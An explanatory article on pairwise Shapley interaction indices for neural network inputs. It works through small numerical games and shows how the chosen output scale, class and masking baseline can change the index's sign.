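# Pairwise interaction indices for neural network inputs: how to compute them and what their sign means

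## Background: masked inputs, contexts and Shapley values

A pairwise interaction index is a signed number that describes how two inputs of a model jointly affect its output, beyond what each does separately. The models here are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters that training fits to data. A network takes in a table row, a sentence or an image and outputs one or more numbers, such as a score for how positive a film review sounds. The index comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. Analysts apply it to a network by treating the pieces of the input as players and the output as the proceeds.

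Negation shows why a measure of pairwise interaction is useful. The word "not" carries little sentiment by itself, but it changes how "good" affects a review's sentiment score. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that a network predicting this score should therefore show an interaction between the two words, and that a network with no detectable interaction needs fixing.

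### A network as a game

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v that assigns a number to every subset of them. In game theory, v(S) is what the players in S can obtain on their own. To turn a network into a game, the analyst fixes one example, such as a review, and picks one output number. The players are the inputs the analyst switches on or off, which can be table columns, words or image patches. The value v(S) is the chosen output when only the inputs in S are present.

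A network usually cannot run with an input missing, because its first layer needs a number in every slot. The analyst therefore masks each absent input by replacing it with a value called the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues list three baselines for their own experiments: a vector of zeros in place of the vector that encodes a word, a word outside the network's vocabulary, and the average of a table column over the training data. Different baselines can give different outputs for the same S. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a method for explaining networks that work on graphs, accordingly treats the baseline and the masking scheme as modelling decisions that define the game.

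To compute v(S), the analyst replaces every input outside S with its baseline value, runs the network once without retraining it, and records the output. Computing the full game takes one run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, which is 8 runs for three inputs and more than a million for twenty. Each game describes only one example, so the same two words may interact quite differently in another review.

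Game theorists set v(∅), the value of the empty set, to zero, because a coalition with no players gains nothing. A network's output need not be zero when all its inputs are masked. Subtracting that output from every v(S) restores the convention without changing the Shapley values, which depend only on differences between values of v.

### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The set of other inputs present while the analyst tests an input is its context. The marginal contribution of input i in context S is the change in output when i joins:

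v(S with i) − v(S)

In a purely additive model this change is the same in every context. In a neural network it generally is not. Take a network with three inputs, a, b and c, and suppose the eight runs gave these outputs:

- v(∅) = 0
- v(a) = 1, v(b) = 1, v(c) = 0
- v(ab) = 4, v(ac) = 1, v(bc) = 2
- v(abc) = 4

Adding a when neither b nor c is present raises the output by 1. Adding it when only b is present raises the output by 3, from 1 to 4. The increase is 1 when only c is present and 2 when both b and c are present. The contribution of a therefore has four values, one for each context, and reducing them to a single number requires averaging them in some way.

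The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of averaging in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", a coalition being a set of players. The randomness has a particular form. Put the inputs in a random order, add them one at a time, and note the change in output when i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all n! orders. Collecting the orders in which i meets the same context gives the usual formula:

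φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every context S that does not contain i, and the context size |S| is the number of inputs in S. The factorials count the orders in which the members of S come first, i comes next, and the remaining inputs follow. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the remaining inputs in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

Since i is equally likely to arrive first, last or anywhere between, every context size receives the same total weight, 1/n, and the contexts of one size share it equally. For three players Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, count the orders out and get weights of 2/6 for the empty context, 1/6 for each context of one player and 2/6 for the context of two. Applied to input a, the calculation is:

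| Context S | v(S) | v(S with a) | Marginal contribution of a | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| b and c | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The products add up to 5/3. In the six orders, a contributes 1, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 2, which also average 10/6 = 5/3. The same procedure gives 13/6 for b and 1/6 for c.

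When there are many inputs, the Shapley value weights individual contexts very unevenly. With twenty inputs, the empty context gets 1/20 of the weight, and the 92,378 contexts of size ten together get another 1/20. A single run with almost everything or almost nothing masked therefore counts much more than one with about half the inputs masked.

Why accept these weights? The standard justification is a set of four axioms, which only the Shapley value satisfies.

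- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each input's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.
- Dummy: an input that adds the same amount in every context receives exactly that amount, and so receives zero if it never adds anything.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same marginal contribution in every context receive the same value.
- Efficiency: the values of all the inputs add up to the output with everything present minus the output with everything masked.

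Shapley needed only three axioms because he worded efficiency so that it also covered players with no influence on the game (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). *TopoSHAP* (2026), which applies the method to networks on topological data, credits the axioms with the adoption of Shapley values in explainable machine learning.

The efficiency axiom rules out the most obvious alternative, a plain average of each input's four marginal contributions, which is known in game theory as the Banzhaf value. These averages are 7/4 for a, 9/4 for b and 1/4 for c. They add up to 17/4, although the network's output rose only from 0 to 4. The Shapley values 5/3, 13/6 and 1/6 add up to exactly 4, so an analyst can present them as a complete division of the prediction.

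### What the single number leaves out

If some part of the output appears only when a and b are both present, efficiency requires that it be assigned to single inputs, because Shapley values have no separate entry for the pair. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) note in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that attribution methods in general cannot represent an interaction directly and must divide its effect among the inputs involved.

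Two further games show how much disappears in the division. In the first, each input works alone: a always adds 5/3, b always adds 13/6 and c always adds 1/6. In the second, b always adds 1/2 and c always adds 1/6, but a does nothing without b, and the two together add a further 10/3. The marginal contributions of a then compare as follows:

| Context | Game above | a works alone | a works only through b |
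|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 5/3 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| c | 1 | 5/3 | 0 |
| b and c | 2 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| Shapley value of a | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

The Shapley values of b and c are also the same in all three games, at 13/6 and 1/6, and the full output is always 4. We therefore cannot tell the games apart from their Shapley values, even though they describe networks that behave quite differently. When b is masked, a keeps its whole effect in one game and loses all of it in another. An auditor cannot tell from the value 5/3 whether a word matters in its own right or only next to another word.

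Lundberg and colleagues give a more everyday example, a small decision tree that predicts a high disease risk only for patients with both fever and cough. With the four combinations of symptoms equally common, the expected risk is 20 before either symptom is known, 40 once a patient is known to have one of them, and 80 for a patient with both. Fever therefore adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which averages to 30, and the same is true of cough. The researchers also asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise between the two symptoms, and an even split was the most popular answer. That split seems sensible, but it would be the same for a tree in which each symptom adds 30 points regardless of the other. A doctor would want to know which tree was in use, since a patient with fever alone is at no risk in the first tree and at raised risk in the second.

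The eight runs of the original game still contain the missing information. Input a contributes 1 in both contexts without b, but 3 and 2 when b is added to them. The pairwise index keeps this comparison by averaging, over contexts, how much one input's presence changes the other's marginal contribution.

### Where the pairwise index came from

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended the value function from the corners of a cube, where each player is either in or out, to the points inside it. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Owen also defined an interaction index for two players, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Murofushi and Soneda, who presented the index in 1993, started from the theory of decisions with several attributes and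 interpreted it as the average added value of putting two elements together. Grabisch extended the index in 1997 to sets of any size, and for a set of one it equals the Shapley value. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, then derived it from versions of the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms, plus a recursive axiom that relates the interaction within a set to the interactions within smaller ones. Fujimoto and colleagues found the recursive axiom rather technical and "tailor-made", and derived the same index without it.

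During these years the main users were specialists in multicriteria decision making, where the players are criteria, such as the price and safety of a car, and v(S) is the weight of a combination of criteria. An early application to networks came from neuroscience, where the players were parts of the network itself. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) computed contributions and interactions from experiments that disable several elements at once. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied the approach to laser experiments on the worm *C. elegans*. They found a negative interaction between two pairs of sensory neurons in three of the four tasks they analysed, meaning that each pair contributed less to the worm's movement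 towards a chemical when the other pair was intact. They had measurements for only 31 of the 256 possible combinations and predicted the others statistically, so the finding depends partly on those predictions.

Machine learning used Shapley values for single inputs before it used the pairwise index. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) traces their use in supervised learning to Lipovetsky and Conklin, who in 2001 used them to explain a model's loss (its error on data), and to work from 2009 onwards that explained individual predictions. Lundberg and colleagues introduced the pairwise index to the field in 2018 as "SHAP interaction values", for models built from decision trees, and a year later Dhamdhere and colleagues compared it with an alternative of their own. By 2026 it was also being used on language models and on models that match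 images with text, according to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). One of these is SigLIP-2, a network that scores how well an image fits a caption. The score depends on which patch of the image goes with which piece of the text, and values for single patches and single words don't capture this pairing.

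## The pairwise index: one input's Shapley value with and without the other

In the three-input game, the presence of b raises a's marginal contribution by 2 when c is masked and by 1 when c is present. The pairwise index of a and b is the average of these, 1.5.

For any two inputs i and j, and any context S that contains neither, the corresponding number is the pair difference:

Δij(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

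Measuring the interaction between inputs i and j against one fixed set of other inputs takes four runs of the network. A simpler measure would be v(ij) − v(i) − v(j), which compares the effect of the two inputs together with the sum of their effects alone. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, this covers only the case where no other input is present, and a full measure must also include the cases where i, j or both join other inputs. For a sentence, the simpler measure would mean testing two words with every other word masked, which is not how the network normally receives them.

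The index averages the pair difference over all 2ⁿ⁻² contexts:

I(i,j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δij(S)

The weights again come from random orders, this time of n − 1 items, because i and j are tied together and arrive as one. The weight of S is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before the pair. Context sizes run from 0 to n − 2, and each size gets a total weight of 1/(n − 1), split equally among the contexts of that size. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens describe the same scheme in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* as a lottery in which every context size is equally likely, as is every context of a given size.

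With three inputs there are only two contexts for each pair, and each has weight 1/2:

| Pair | Context | Both − first − second + neither | Pair difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | none | 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 2 | |
| a and b | c | 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| a and c | none | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 | |
| a and c | b | 4 − 4 − 2 + 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| b and c | none | 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 1 | |
| b and c | a | 4 − 4 − 1 + 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

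A positive index means that, on average over contexts, each input adds more to the output when the other is present.

The index for a and b distinguishes the three games, which Shapley values could not do. It is 1.5 in the original game, 0 in the game where a works alone, and 10/3 in the game where a works only through b.

The index has the same unit as the output and doubles when the output doubles. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) conclude from this property, for a closely related family of indices, that the indices can be used to compare interactions within one function. Comparing them between functions requires normalizing them first. An index of 1.5 is large in a game whose output runs from 0 to 4, but it would be tiny if the output ran into the thousands.

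### Keeping the other input always present or always masked

The same index can also be computed from two ordinary Shapley calculations. The first keeps j at its real value in every run, and the second keeps it at its baseline. In both, j is no longer a player, which leaves n − 1 players.

In a game with n − 1 players, the Shapley weight of a context S is |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. These are exactly the weights in the definition of the index. With j always present, i contributes v(S with i and j) − v(S with j) in context S. With j always masked, it contributes v(S with i) − v(S). Subtracting the second from the first gives Δij(S), and since the weights are equal, the whole sums subtract in the same way:

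I(i,j) = φ(i, with j always present) − φ(i, with j always masked)

This is the recursive axiom of Grabisch and Roubens, applied to a pair. The axiom has the same form for larger sets. For example, the interaction of three inputs is the interaction of two of them with the third always present, minus their interaction with the third always masked.

In the example, keeping b present leaves a game between a and c. Input a contributes 3 if it is added before c and 2 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 2.5. With b masked, a contributes 1 in either order, so its Shapley value is 1. The pairwise index for a and b is the difference, 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

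Starting from b's Shapley value gives the same result. With a always present, b contributes 3 whether it arrives before or after c. With a masked, b contributes 1 if it arrives before c and 2 if it arrives after, which averages to 1.5. The difference is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

The two calculations give the same result in every game, I(i,j) = I(j,i), because swapping i and j in the pair difference only swaps its two negative terms, and the weight of a context depends only on its size. Each pair therefore needs only one calculation, but the index cannot show which input acts on which. For example, a reader would say that "not" modifies "good" in "not good", but the index measures only how far the joint effect of the two words departs from the sum of their separate effects.

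A third route treats the pair as one player. Rearranging the pair difference gives

Δij(S) = [v(S with i and j) − v(S)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)] − [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the pair's contribution when it arrives as a unit. The other two are each input's contribution with the other masked. Averaging with the same weights turns each bracket into a Shapley value in a game of n − 1 players. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) rearranges this, describing the joint importance of two players as the sum of their individual importances when the other is absent, plus their interaction. In the example, the merged player ab contributes 4 both before and after c, so its Shapley value is 4. Subtracting 1 for a without b and 1.5 for b without a gives an interaction of 1.5.

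Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) use this version to introduce the index for neural networks in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, and prove that it agrees with the version that holds one input fixed. Their example is the phrase "green hand", meaning a novice. The two words identify the person together, so it is natural to treat them as one player and compare its value with what the words contribute separately.

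### Adding up the Möbius terms

The output of any game splits into one term for every set of inputs. The Möbius term m(T) is the part of v(T) that remains after subtracting the terms of all smaller sets inside T. Economists know these terms as Harsanyi dividends. In the example, once v(∅) = 0 is in place, they are:

- m(a) = 1, m(b) = 1, m(c) = 0
- m(ab) = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, m(ac) = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, m(bc) = 2 − 1 − 0 = 1
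- m(abc) = 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 1) = −1

The value v(S) is the sum of the terms of all sets contained in S. The pair difference of i and j is the sum of the terms of sets that contain both inputs and whose other members are all in the context. For a and b, it is m(ab) = 2 when c is masked and m(ab) + m(abc) = 1 when c is present.

Averaging over contexts then gives the index in its most compact form:

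I(i,j) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − 1), over all sets T that contain both i and j

The divisor can be derived from a game whose output is 1 when every input in T, including i and j, is present and 0 otherwise. If j is always present, each of the other |T| − 1 members of T is equally likely to arrive last and complete the set, so i gets a Shapley value of 1/(|T| − 1). If j is always masked, the set is never complete and i gets 0. The index for this game is the difference, 1/(|T| − 1). Every game is a sum of such games weighted by its Möbius terms, and the index is linear, so the index for a and b is 2/1 + (−1)/2 = 1.5.

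By the formula, a pairwise index also includes terms that involve other inputs. A three-input term adds half its value to the index of each of its three pairs, and an eleven-input term adds a tenth of its value to the index of each of its pairs. In the example, the pair a and c has no Möbius term of its own, and its index of −0.5 comes entirely from m(abc).

It also yields a useful check on a table of computed indices. Fix one input i and add up its indices with all the others. A term m(T) that contains i appears once for each of its |T| − 1 other members, each time divided by |T| − 1, so it enters the sum exactly once. The total is

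Σ I(i,j) over all j = [i's contribution with everything else present] − [i's contribution with everything else masked]

*Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the properties of the index. For a, the indices 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, and a's contribution rises from 1 when it is alone to 2 when it arrives last. For b, the sum is 2 and the contribution rises from 1 to 3. For c, the sum is 0, and c contributes nothing whether it is alone or arrives last. The right-hand side needs only four runs of the network, however many inputs there are, so the check takes very little compute.

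Unlike Shapley values, the pairwise indices are not shares of the prediction. In the example, the three Shapley values add up to the full output of 4. Adding the three pairwise indices brings the total to 5.5, and adding the index of the triple, −1, brings it to 4.5. It is therefore wrong to say that a pair "accounts for 1.5 of the 4 points". *Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes a different index, calls this failure to add up a critical caveat. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) treats the index as a supplement to the Shapley value and warns against reading it as the part of the total that a group of inputs receives.

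The indices of all sets together determine the game, and Grabisch and colleagues give formulas for converting them back into Möbius terms. In a three-input game, the pair term is m(ab) = I(a,b) − ½ I(a,b,c). Here I(a,b) = 1.5 and I(a,b,c) = −1, so m(ab) = 2. An analyst who has computed only the pairwise indices doesn't have I(a,b,c), and so cannot tell how much of a score of 1.5 belongs to the pair alone.

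### When the other input is an ordinary player

"The Shapley value of a with b, minus its value without b" is a fair summary of the index, but it can lead to a mistake. Suppose an analyst uses software to compute Shapley values for all three inputs and gets 5/3 for a. Then she removes b from the list of players, leaves it masked, and gets 1. The difference is 2/3, but the index is 1.5.

In her first calculation, she treated b as an ordinary player, so b arrived after a in half of the orders, and in those orders a gained nothing from b. The index requires b to be present from the start. In stating the recursive property, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the fixed input, which always takes part, from "an ordinary player that may cooperate with others".

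We can see what she has computed by counting the orders in which the inputs can arrive. Input b affects a's contribution only when b arrives before a. Of the six orders, c arrives after both in one (b, a, c) and before a in two (b, c, a) and (c, b, a). Her number is therefore 2 × 1/6 + 1 × 2/6 = 2/3. The weights add up to 1/2, so this is not an average of the pair differences. Larger context sizes also get more total weight. With n inputs, all the contexts of size s together get (s + 1)/(n(n − 1)), whereas the index gives every size the same total weight.

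Because the other quantity gives more weight to the pair difference with c present, it can even have the opposite sign from the index. If the pair difference were 5 with c masked and −4 with c present, the index would be (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5, but the other quantity would be 5/6 − 8/6 = −0.5.

The mistaken version counts b among the inputs that share each Möbius term m(T), so it divides m(T) by |T|, whereas the index divides it by |T| − 1. The sum is 2/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) studies this sum for groups of any size under the name "Intersection Shapley value" and presents it alongside the interaction index as a separate measure.

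The mistake is hard to notice because this quantity is symmetric too. Removing a from the list of players lowers b's Shapley value from 13/6 to 3/2, which is again a change of 2/3. Game theorists call this property balanced contributions, and Roger Myerson used it in 1980 to characterize the Shapley value. So getting the same number from both sides is no sign that the calculation is right. The sum check does expose the error, because the mistaken scores of a, 2/3 with b and −1/3 with c, add up to 1/3 instead of 1.

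A similar mistake is to subtract the ordinary Shapley values of a and b from the value of the merged player, which gives 4 − 5/3 − 13/6 = 1/6. This error is worse because the pair's own term, m(ab), cancels completely. The merged player receives all of m(ab), while a and b each receive half. The 1/6 comes entirely from m(abc).

| Calculation | Result | Part due to m(ab) = 2 | Part due to m(abc) = −1 |
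|---|---|---|---|
| a with b always present, minus a with b masked | 1.5 | 2 | −1/2 |
| merged ab, minus a and b each with the other masked | 1.5 | 2 | −1/2 |
| a with b as an ordinary player, minus a with b masked | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| merged ab, minus the ordinary Shapley values of a and b | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

### The index as an integral

Owen's multilinear extension, the function that fills in the inside of the cube, gives one more form. Let each input be present independently of the others, input i with probability xᵢ. The extension g(x) is then the expected output. Written with Möbius terms, it is a polynomial in which each term is multiplied by the probabilities of its members. For the example,

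g = x_a + x_b + 2 x_a x_b + x_b x_c − x_a x_b x_c

Differentiating once with respect to x_a and once with respect to x_b leaves 2 − x_c. This is the expected pair difference when c is present with probability x_c, and it falls from 2 to 1 as that probability rises from 0 to 1. The index is the integral of this mixed derivative along the diagonal of the cube, where all the probabilities have one common value t:

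I(i,j) = ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (t, …, t) dt

Here that is the integral of 2 − t from 0 to 1, which is 1.5. In general, differentiating a Möbius term m(T) twice leaves |T| − 2 factors of t. The integral of t^(|T|−2) from 0 to 1 is 1/(|T| − 1), so m(T) is again divided by |T| − 1.

In Marichal and Mathonet's interpretation of the integral, every player joins independently with the same unknown probability, and the index averages over all possible values of that probability. For a network, this means drawing a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1, masking each input outside the pair independently at that rate, and recording the pair difference. The expected value of this difference is I(i,j). All the inputs must share the same rate within a draw. If each input's rate were drawn separately, the expected value would be the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all contexts equally and equals the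 mixed derivative at the centre of the cube. With three inputs, the two indices always coincide because there are only two contexts and both schemes give each a weight of 1/2, so the example cannot show the difference between them.

Along the diagonal, the mixed derivative is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 2, so its values at n − 1 points determine the integral. *TN-SHAP-G* uses this kind of structure. It fits a compact multilinear model to the network's outputs on masked inputs, then computes Shapley values and interactions by evaluating that model at a modest number of points, without running the network again.

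### Which axioms single out this index

Other weights on the pair differences would also give a symmetric number. Grabisch and Roubens justified the index's weights with a uniqueness theorem about rules that assign a number to every set of inputs in every game. The theorem uses five axioms: linearity, dummy, symmetry, efficiency and recursion. The first four are the Shapley axioms, adapted to sets of inputs. The dummy axiom also requires that a dummy input have zero interaction with any set of other inputs, and efficiency still applies only to the values of single inputs.

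Only the Shapley interaction index satisfies all five axioms. Fujimoto and colleagues show how the axioms rule out other indices in stages. Linearity alone makes a pair's index a weighted sum of the outputs v(S). With the dummy axiom added, the outputs can enter only through pair differences. With symmetry, a context's weight can depend only on its size and the number of inputs. Efficiency then makes the single-input values Shapley values, and recursion extends the index from single inputs to pairs, from pairs to triples, and so on.

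Once the single-input values are Shapley values, though, the recursive axiom just defines the pairwise index as the difference between two of them. Anyone who doubts that this difference is the right measure of interaction will doubt the axiom for the same reason. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms are needed only for single inputs, since the recursive axiom determines everything else.

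Grabisch and Roubens also gave a second recursive axiom, based on the merged player. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, recall that the two versions are equivalent given linearity, dummy and symmetry. They extend the recursive approach to games in which a player can take part at several levels rather than only being present or absent.

The later axioms of Fujimoto and colleagues do not use recursion. They begin with additivity, a weaker form of linearity, and two conditions on signs. If adding an input never lowers the output, no single input may have a negative value. If no pair difference in the game is negative, no pair may have a negative index, and a matching condition covers larger sets. Together with the dummy and symmetry axioms and the axiom described next, these conditions make the index a weighted average of pair differences,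 with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The first three axioms of Grabisch and Roubens alone do not guarantee this.

The new axiom concerns partnerships, which are sets of inputs that have no effect on the output until all of them are present. For example, "green" and "hand" would form a partnership if neither word alone helped identify a novice. Because a partnership behaves like a single player, Fujimoto and colleagues require the interaction among its inputs to equal the value of the single player that replaces them.

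This requirement fixes the weights. If i and j form a partnership, then v(S with i) and v(S with j) both equal v(S), so the pair difference reduces to v(S with i and j) − v(S), the marginal contribution of the merged player in a game of n − 1 players. By efficiency, the merged player's value is its Shapley value, which has weights |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. The pair's index must match this value in every game where i and j are partners, so it must use the same weights. By symmetry and linearity, those weights apply to every pair in every game.

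Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the new axiom is equivalent to the old one, given linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships. The advantage of the new axiom is that readers can judge it directly, by asking how much a partnership is worth.

Reasonable people could value a pair of partners differently. Suppose the output is 1 when a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, so that a and b are partners. Treated as one player alongside c, they have a Shapley value of 1/2, which is their pairwise index. Treated as separate players, they receive 1/3 each, or 2/3 together. The chaining index of Marichal and Roubens gives the pair 2/3. This index is always twice the quantity that an analyst gets by treating b as an ordinary player. It also has its own uniqueness theorem, which requires the interaction within a partnership to be a fixed multiple of each partner's value.

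## Choosing the output and the replacement for a masked input

To compute the values v(S) used in the formula for I(i,j), an analyst has to choose which output number to record, what to replace a masked input with, and how to divide the example into inputs. Changing any of these choices can reverse the sign of the index, even when the network stays the same.

### Logits, probabilities and losses

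A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes and a single logit z, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and z equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a network has two inputs, and each adds 2 to the logit whether or not the other is present. If the logit is −3 with both masked, the four runs give −3, −1, −1 and 1, and the pair difference is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.047, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.731, and their pair difference is about +0.24. If the logit with both masked is 0 instead, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and their pair difference is about −0.28. With two inputs there is only one context, so these pair differences are also the indices.

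| Recorded output | I(i,j), starting logit −3 | I(i,j), starting logit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit (log-odds) | 0 | 0 |
| Probability p | +0.24 | −0.28 |
| Log probability, log p | −0.74 | −0.46 |
| Loss, −log p | +0.74 | +0.46 |

The probability curve is S-shaped and steepest at a logit of 0. Starting from a logit of −3, the second input raises the probability more than the first because the curve is steeper there. Starting from 0, the second input raises it less because the curve is already flattening. The index is therefore positive for starting logits below −2 and negative above. The log probability curve bends downwards everywhere, so for this network its index is negative from any starting logit.

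The loss in the last row is a standard measure of error for the correct class, and a positive index is easy to misread when the loss is the output. From a starting logit of −3, the first input cuts the loss from 3.05 to 1.31, and the second then cuts it further to 0.31. The index is positive even though the second input helps less than the first, because both effects are reductions. Zhang and colleagues allow either the score of the true class or the loss as the output, so a reader has to check which one an analyst used.

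In a larger network, the starting logit depends on which other inputs are present. Suppose a third input adds 3 to it. The first two then have a pair difference of +0.24 on the probability when the third is masked and −0.28 when it is present, and their index is about −0.02. The network only adds the three inputs' contributions to the logit, so these nonzero values come from converting the logit to a probability.

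Single-input scores also depend on the choice of output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) explains three outputs of one model. An input's Shapley value depends only on that input's own value when the output is the log-odds, but it also depends on the values of the other inputs when the output is the probability or the yes-or-no decision. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) finds that the order of the most important inputs differs between log-odds and probability.

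Researchers in other sciences faced this difficulty long before anyone explained neural networks. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that any nonlinear rescaling of an additive trait creates interactions that are detectable with enough data. In psychology, *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same point about converting between probabilities and logits.

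Some interactions keep their sign when the output is rescaled. For example, if in a given context i raises the output when j is masked but lowers it when j is present, i's effect reverses. The pair difference is the second effect minus the first, so it is negative. Any increasing transformation of the output preserves the direction of both effects, so the pair difference is negative whether the output is the logit, the probability or the log probability. If neither input reverses the other's effect, and no effect is exactly zero, some increasing transformation makes the four outputs additive. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* describes this distinction in terms of whether the lines on an interaction graph cross.

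The right output depends on the question. A doctor who acts on a predicted risk may care how two symptoms jointly change the probability. A researcher who wants to know whether a network does something other than add the evidence from two inputs should use the log-odds, because on that scale the index is zero for a model that only adds evidence. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the log-odds of the correct class as an example of a suitable output for image classifiers. For experiments on drug combinations, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends the logit as the default and two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The same advice suits networks, because the analyst can compare scales by transforming the recorded outputs and recomputing the index, without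 running the network again.

### Which class

In a two-class model, switching the output to the other class's probability reverses the sign of every interaction index. That probability is 1 − p, and the constant cancels in the pair difference (1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0), which leaves only the −p terms. The +0.24 above becomes −0.24. Indices computed from log-odds also change sign. Two words with a positive interaction in the "positive review" score therefore have a negative interaction in the "negative review" score, and neither sign is more correct.

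If the output is a log probability instead, the indices for the two classes differ by the logit's index, because log p − log(1 − p) is the logit. In the additive example, the logit's index is zero, so both classes have an index of −0.74.

With more than two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so a pair's indices computed on them add up to 0 across the classes. A pair with a positive index for "dog" must have a negative one for at least one other class, though not necessarily for "cat". Indices computed on raw logits don't have to add up to 0. Adding the same quantity to the logits of all classes leaves every probability unchanged, even if that quantity is an interaction between i and j. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have different indices for the same pair on the logit of one class. The log-odds of that class against all the others avoid this problem, because they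 are determined by the probabilities.

The class must also stay fixed across the masked runs. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which explains image classifiers, records the logit of one target class, whatever label the network gives to a masked image. If the analyst instead recorded the score of the top class in each run, the v(S) values in a single pair difference could be scores for different classes.

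### How a fixed baseline sets the sign

The simplest way to mask an input is to replace it with one fixed value. Suppose the network's output contains a product term c·xᵢxⱼ, and the baselines of the two inputs are bᵢ and bⱼ. The four runs give

Δij = c·xᵢxⱼ − c·xᵢbⱼ − c·bᵢxⱼ + c·bᵢbⱼ = c(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ)

Any part of the output that depends on only one of the two inputs cancels. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives this expression for a model with one product term. The result doesn't depend on the other inputs, so it is also the index.

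Let c = 1, xᵢ = 3 and xⱼ = 2, so that the network and the example are fixed and only the baselines vary. With both baselines at 0, the index is 3 × 2 = 6. If bⱼ changes to 5, the index becomes 3 × (−3) = −9, because unmasking input j now lowers its value from 5 to 2 instead of raising it from 0 to 2. If bᵢ then changes to 4, the index is (−1) × (−3) = 3, which is positive again.

For any smooth function, not only a product term, the pair difference in a given context is (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) times the average mixed derivative over the rectangle between the baselines and the actual values. The same two factors appear in Integrated Hessians, an interaction method for networks from *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021). This method uses second derivatives along the line from baseline to input. The sign therefore depends on both how the network couples the two inputs and which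 side of its baseline each input lies on.

An input that equals its baseline gets an index of zero with every other input, because masking it changes nothing. With a black (zero) baseline, a black patch of an image therefore gets only zero indices, even if the network relies on the patch being black. This is one reason to avoid a zero baseline for images. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it "almost always wrong" for images in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and prefer a blurred or average image. They also report that Sturmfels and colleagues found that zero and mean baselines can disagree on the sign for most inputs, in tests of a gradient-based method for scoring single inputs.

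A masked example may not be neutral either. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that scores film reviews from −1 to 1. The full sentence scored 0.81, and the fully masked one scored 0.54. On a bounded output like this, the starting score can affect the sign of an interaction, as the starting logit did above, so the baseline and the output have to be considered together.

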